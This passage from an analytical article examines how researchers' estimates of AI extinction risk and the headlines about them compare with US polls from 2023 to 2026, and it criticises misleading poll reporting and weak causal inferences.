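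A reporter could have used the survey to make Hubinger look like an outlier or fairly ordinary among researchers. When AI Impacts asked about the next 100 years, the median answer was 5%, and Hubinger's estimate was at least twice that for a period a tenth as long. But 41% of the people who answered that question gave 10% or more, although most of them were presumably thinking of a much longer period than he was. Both comparisons also rely on answers from October 2023.

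Leaving the survey out probably made the field look more worried than the available evidence showed. Every percentage in Scribner's list of individual estimates is at least twice the median. The people on such lists are there because they are famous or have said something striking, and a researcher who would answer 1% has little reason to announce it. (Scribner did include Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust but didn't give a number.)

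### The polls before and after

Polls already showed widespread concern before Coxon resigned. The table lists four American polls about extinction or the pace of AI. Details of the July 2023 poll come from the Harvard paper. The October 2025 figures come from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post and so a weaker source than the pollster's own report would be.

| Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
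| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 1,001 voters, YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | Should mitigating the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war? | 70% agreed |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults, YouGov for Yahoo News | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults, Public First for Politico | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
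| Published October 8, 2026 | US adults, AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

(The questions are paraphrased, except that the first closely follows the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement.)

The July 2023 result is the most useful for judging the 5% figure's effect. Seven in ten voters agreed that extinction from AI deserved global attention six months before "5%" appeared in headlines, so those headlines can't have created the concern. But the slogan about half of researchers and a 10% risk was already circulating, and famous researchers and company heads had signed the statement. Agreement also depends heavily on who is asked, as only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates endorsed the same sentence in 2024.

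SmarterArticles compares polls from October 2025 and September 2026 and concludes that belief "rose on cue". The comparison doesn't support this. In the first poll, 53% called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely, while in the second, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of it, which is a much lower threshold. If only "significant" and "almost certain" count, the later figure is 37%, and belief seems to have fallen by 16 points.

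A person who agreed with the median researcher could have counted as unworried in YouGov's 2025 poll and worried in Public First's 2026 poll without changing their mind. The Harvard survey labelled its 5–20% band "unlikely", and someone who thinks of 5% that way wouldn't have told YouGov that the end of humanity was somewhat likely. But they might well have told Public First that the risk was moderate, since 5% is a high chance of something so bad.

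The headlines on the September poll shared some faults with those on AI Impacts' survey. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded 63% up to "about two-thirds" in its text. Landymore (2026) did the same in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. His title also uses "terrified", a feeling the reported answers don't measure, and "now", which implies a change that can't be shown without an earlier poll.

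Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. About a fifth chose neither, perhaps because some wanted a slowdown, which neither option clearly offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. By October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

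### Why the polls can't isolate a number

The published results don't separate people who had heard a particular estimate from people who hadn't. Even if they did, the two groups would differ in other ways, because people who follow AI news may have been more worried, or less, to begin with.

Respondents to the Politico poll were also reacting to other events from the same few days. Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development on September 12, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed the extinction warnings on September 11 and again on September 13, the day the poll opened. About half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That suspicion applies much less to AI Impacts' respondents, most of whom don't work for the companies concerned. Some people might therefore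 find the survey's lower number more credible than Hubinger's, though nobody has tested that either.

Americans were also turning against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg reports that most Americans came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, and that by September at least 71% opposed having one built nearby. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI companies as worried about public dislike even before the warnings. According to SmarterArticles, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Pew asked the same question each time, so its results are better evidence of change than the extinction polls. The whole rise came before Coxon resigned.

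Lichtenberg offers another explanation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones. If it happened in September, much of the persuasion came from repetition, and a different percentage might have had nearly the same effect.

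Repeating the Politico poll with identical wording would help track opinion, but it would not be precise enough to detect the effect of the survey's 5% median. Each poll has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about three points. If a fifth of adults had heard the 5% figure, and a tenth of them had changed their answer because of it, the total would move by at most two points.
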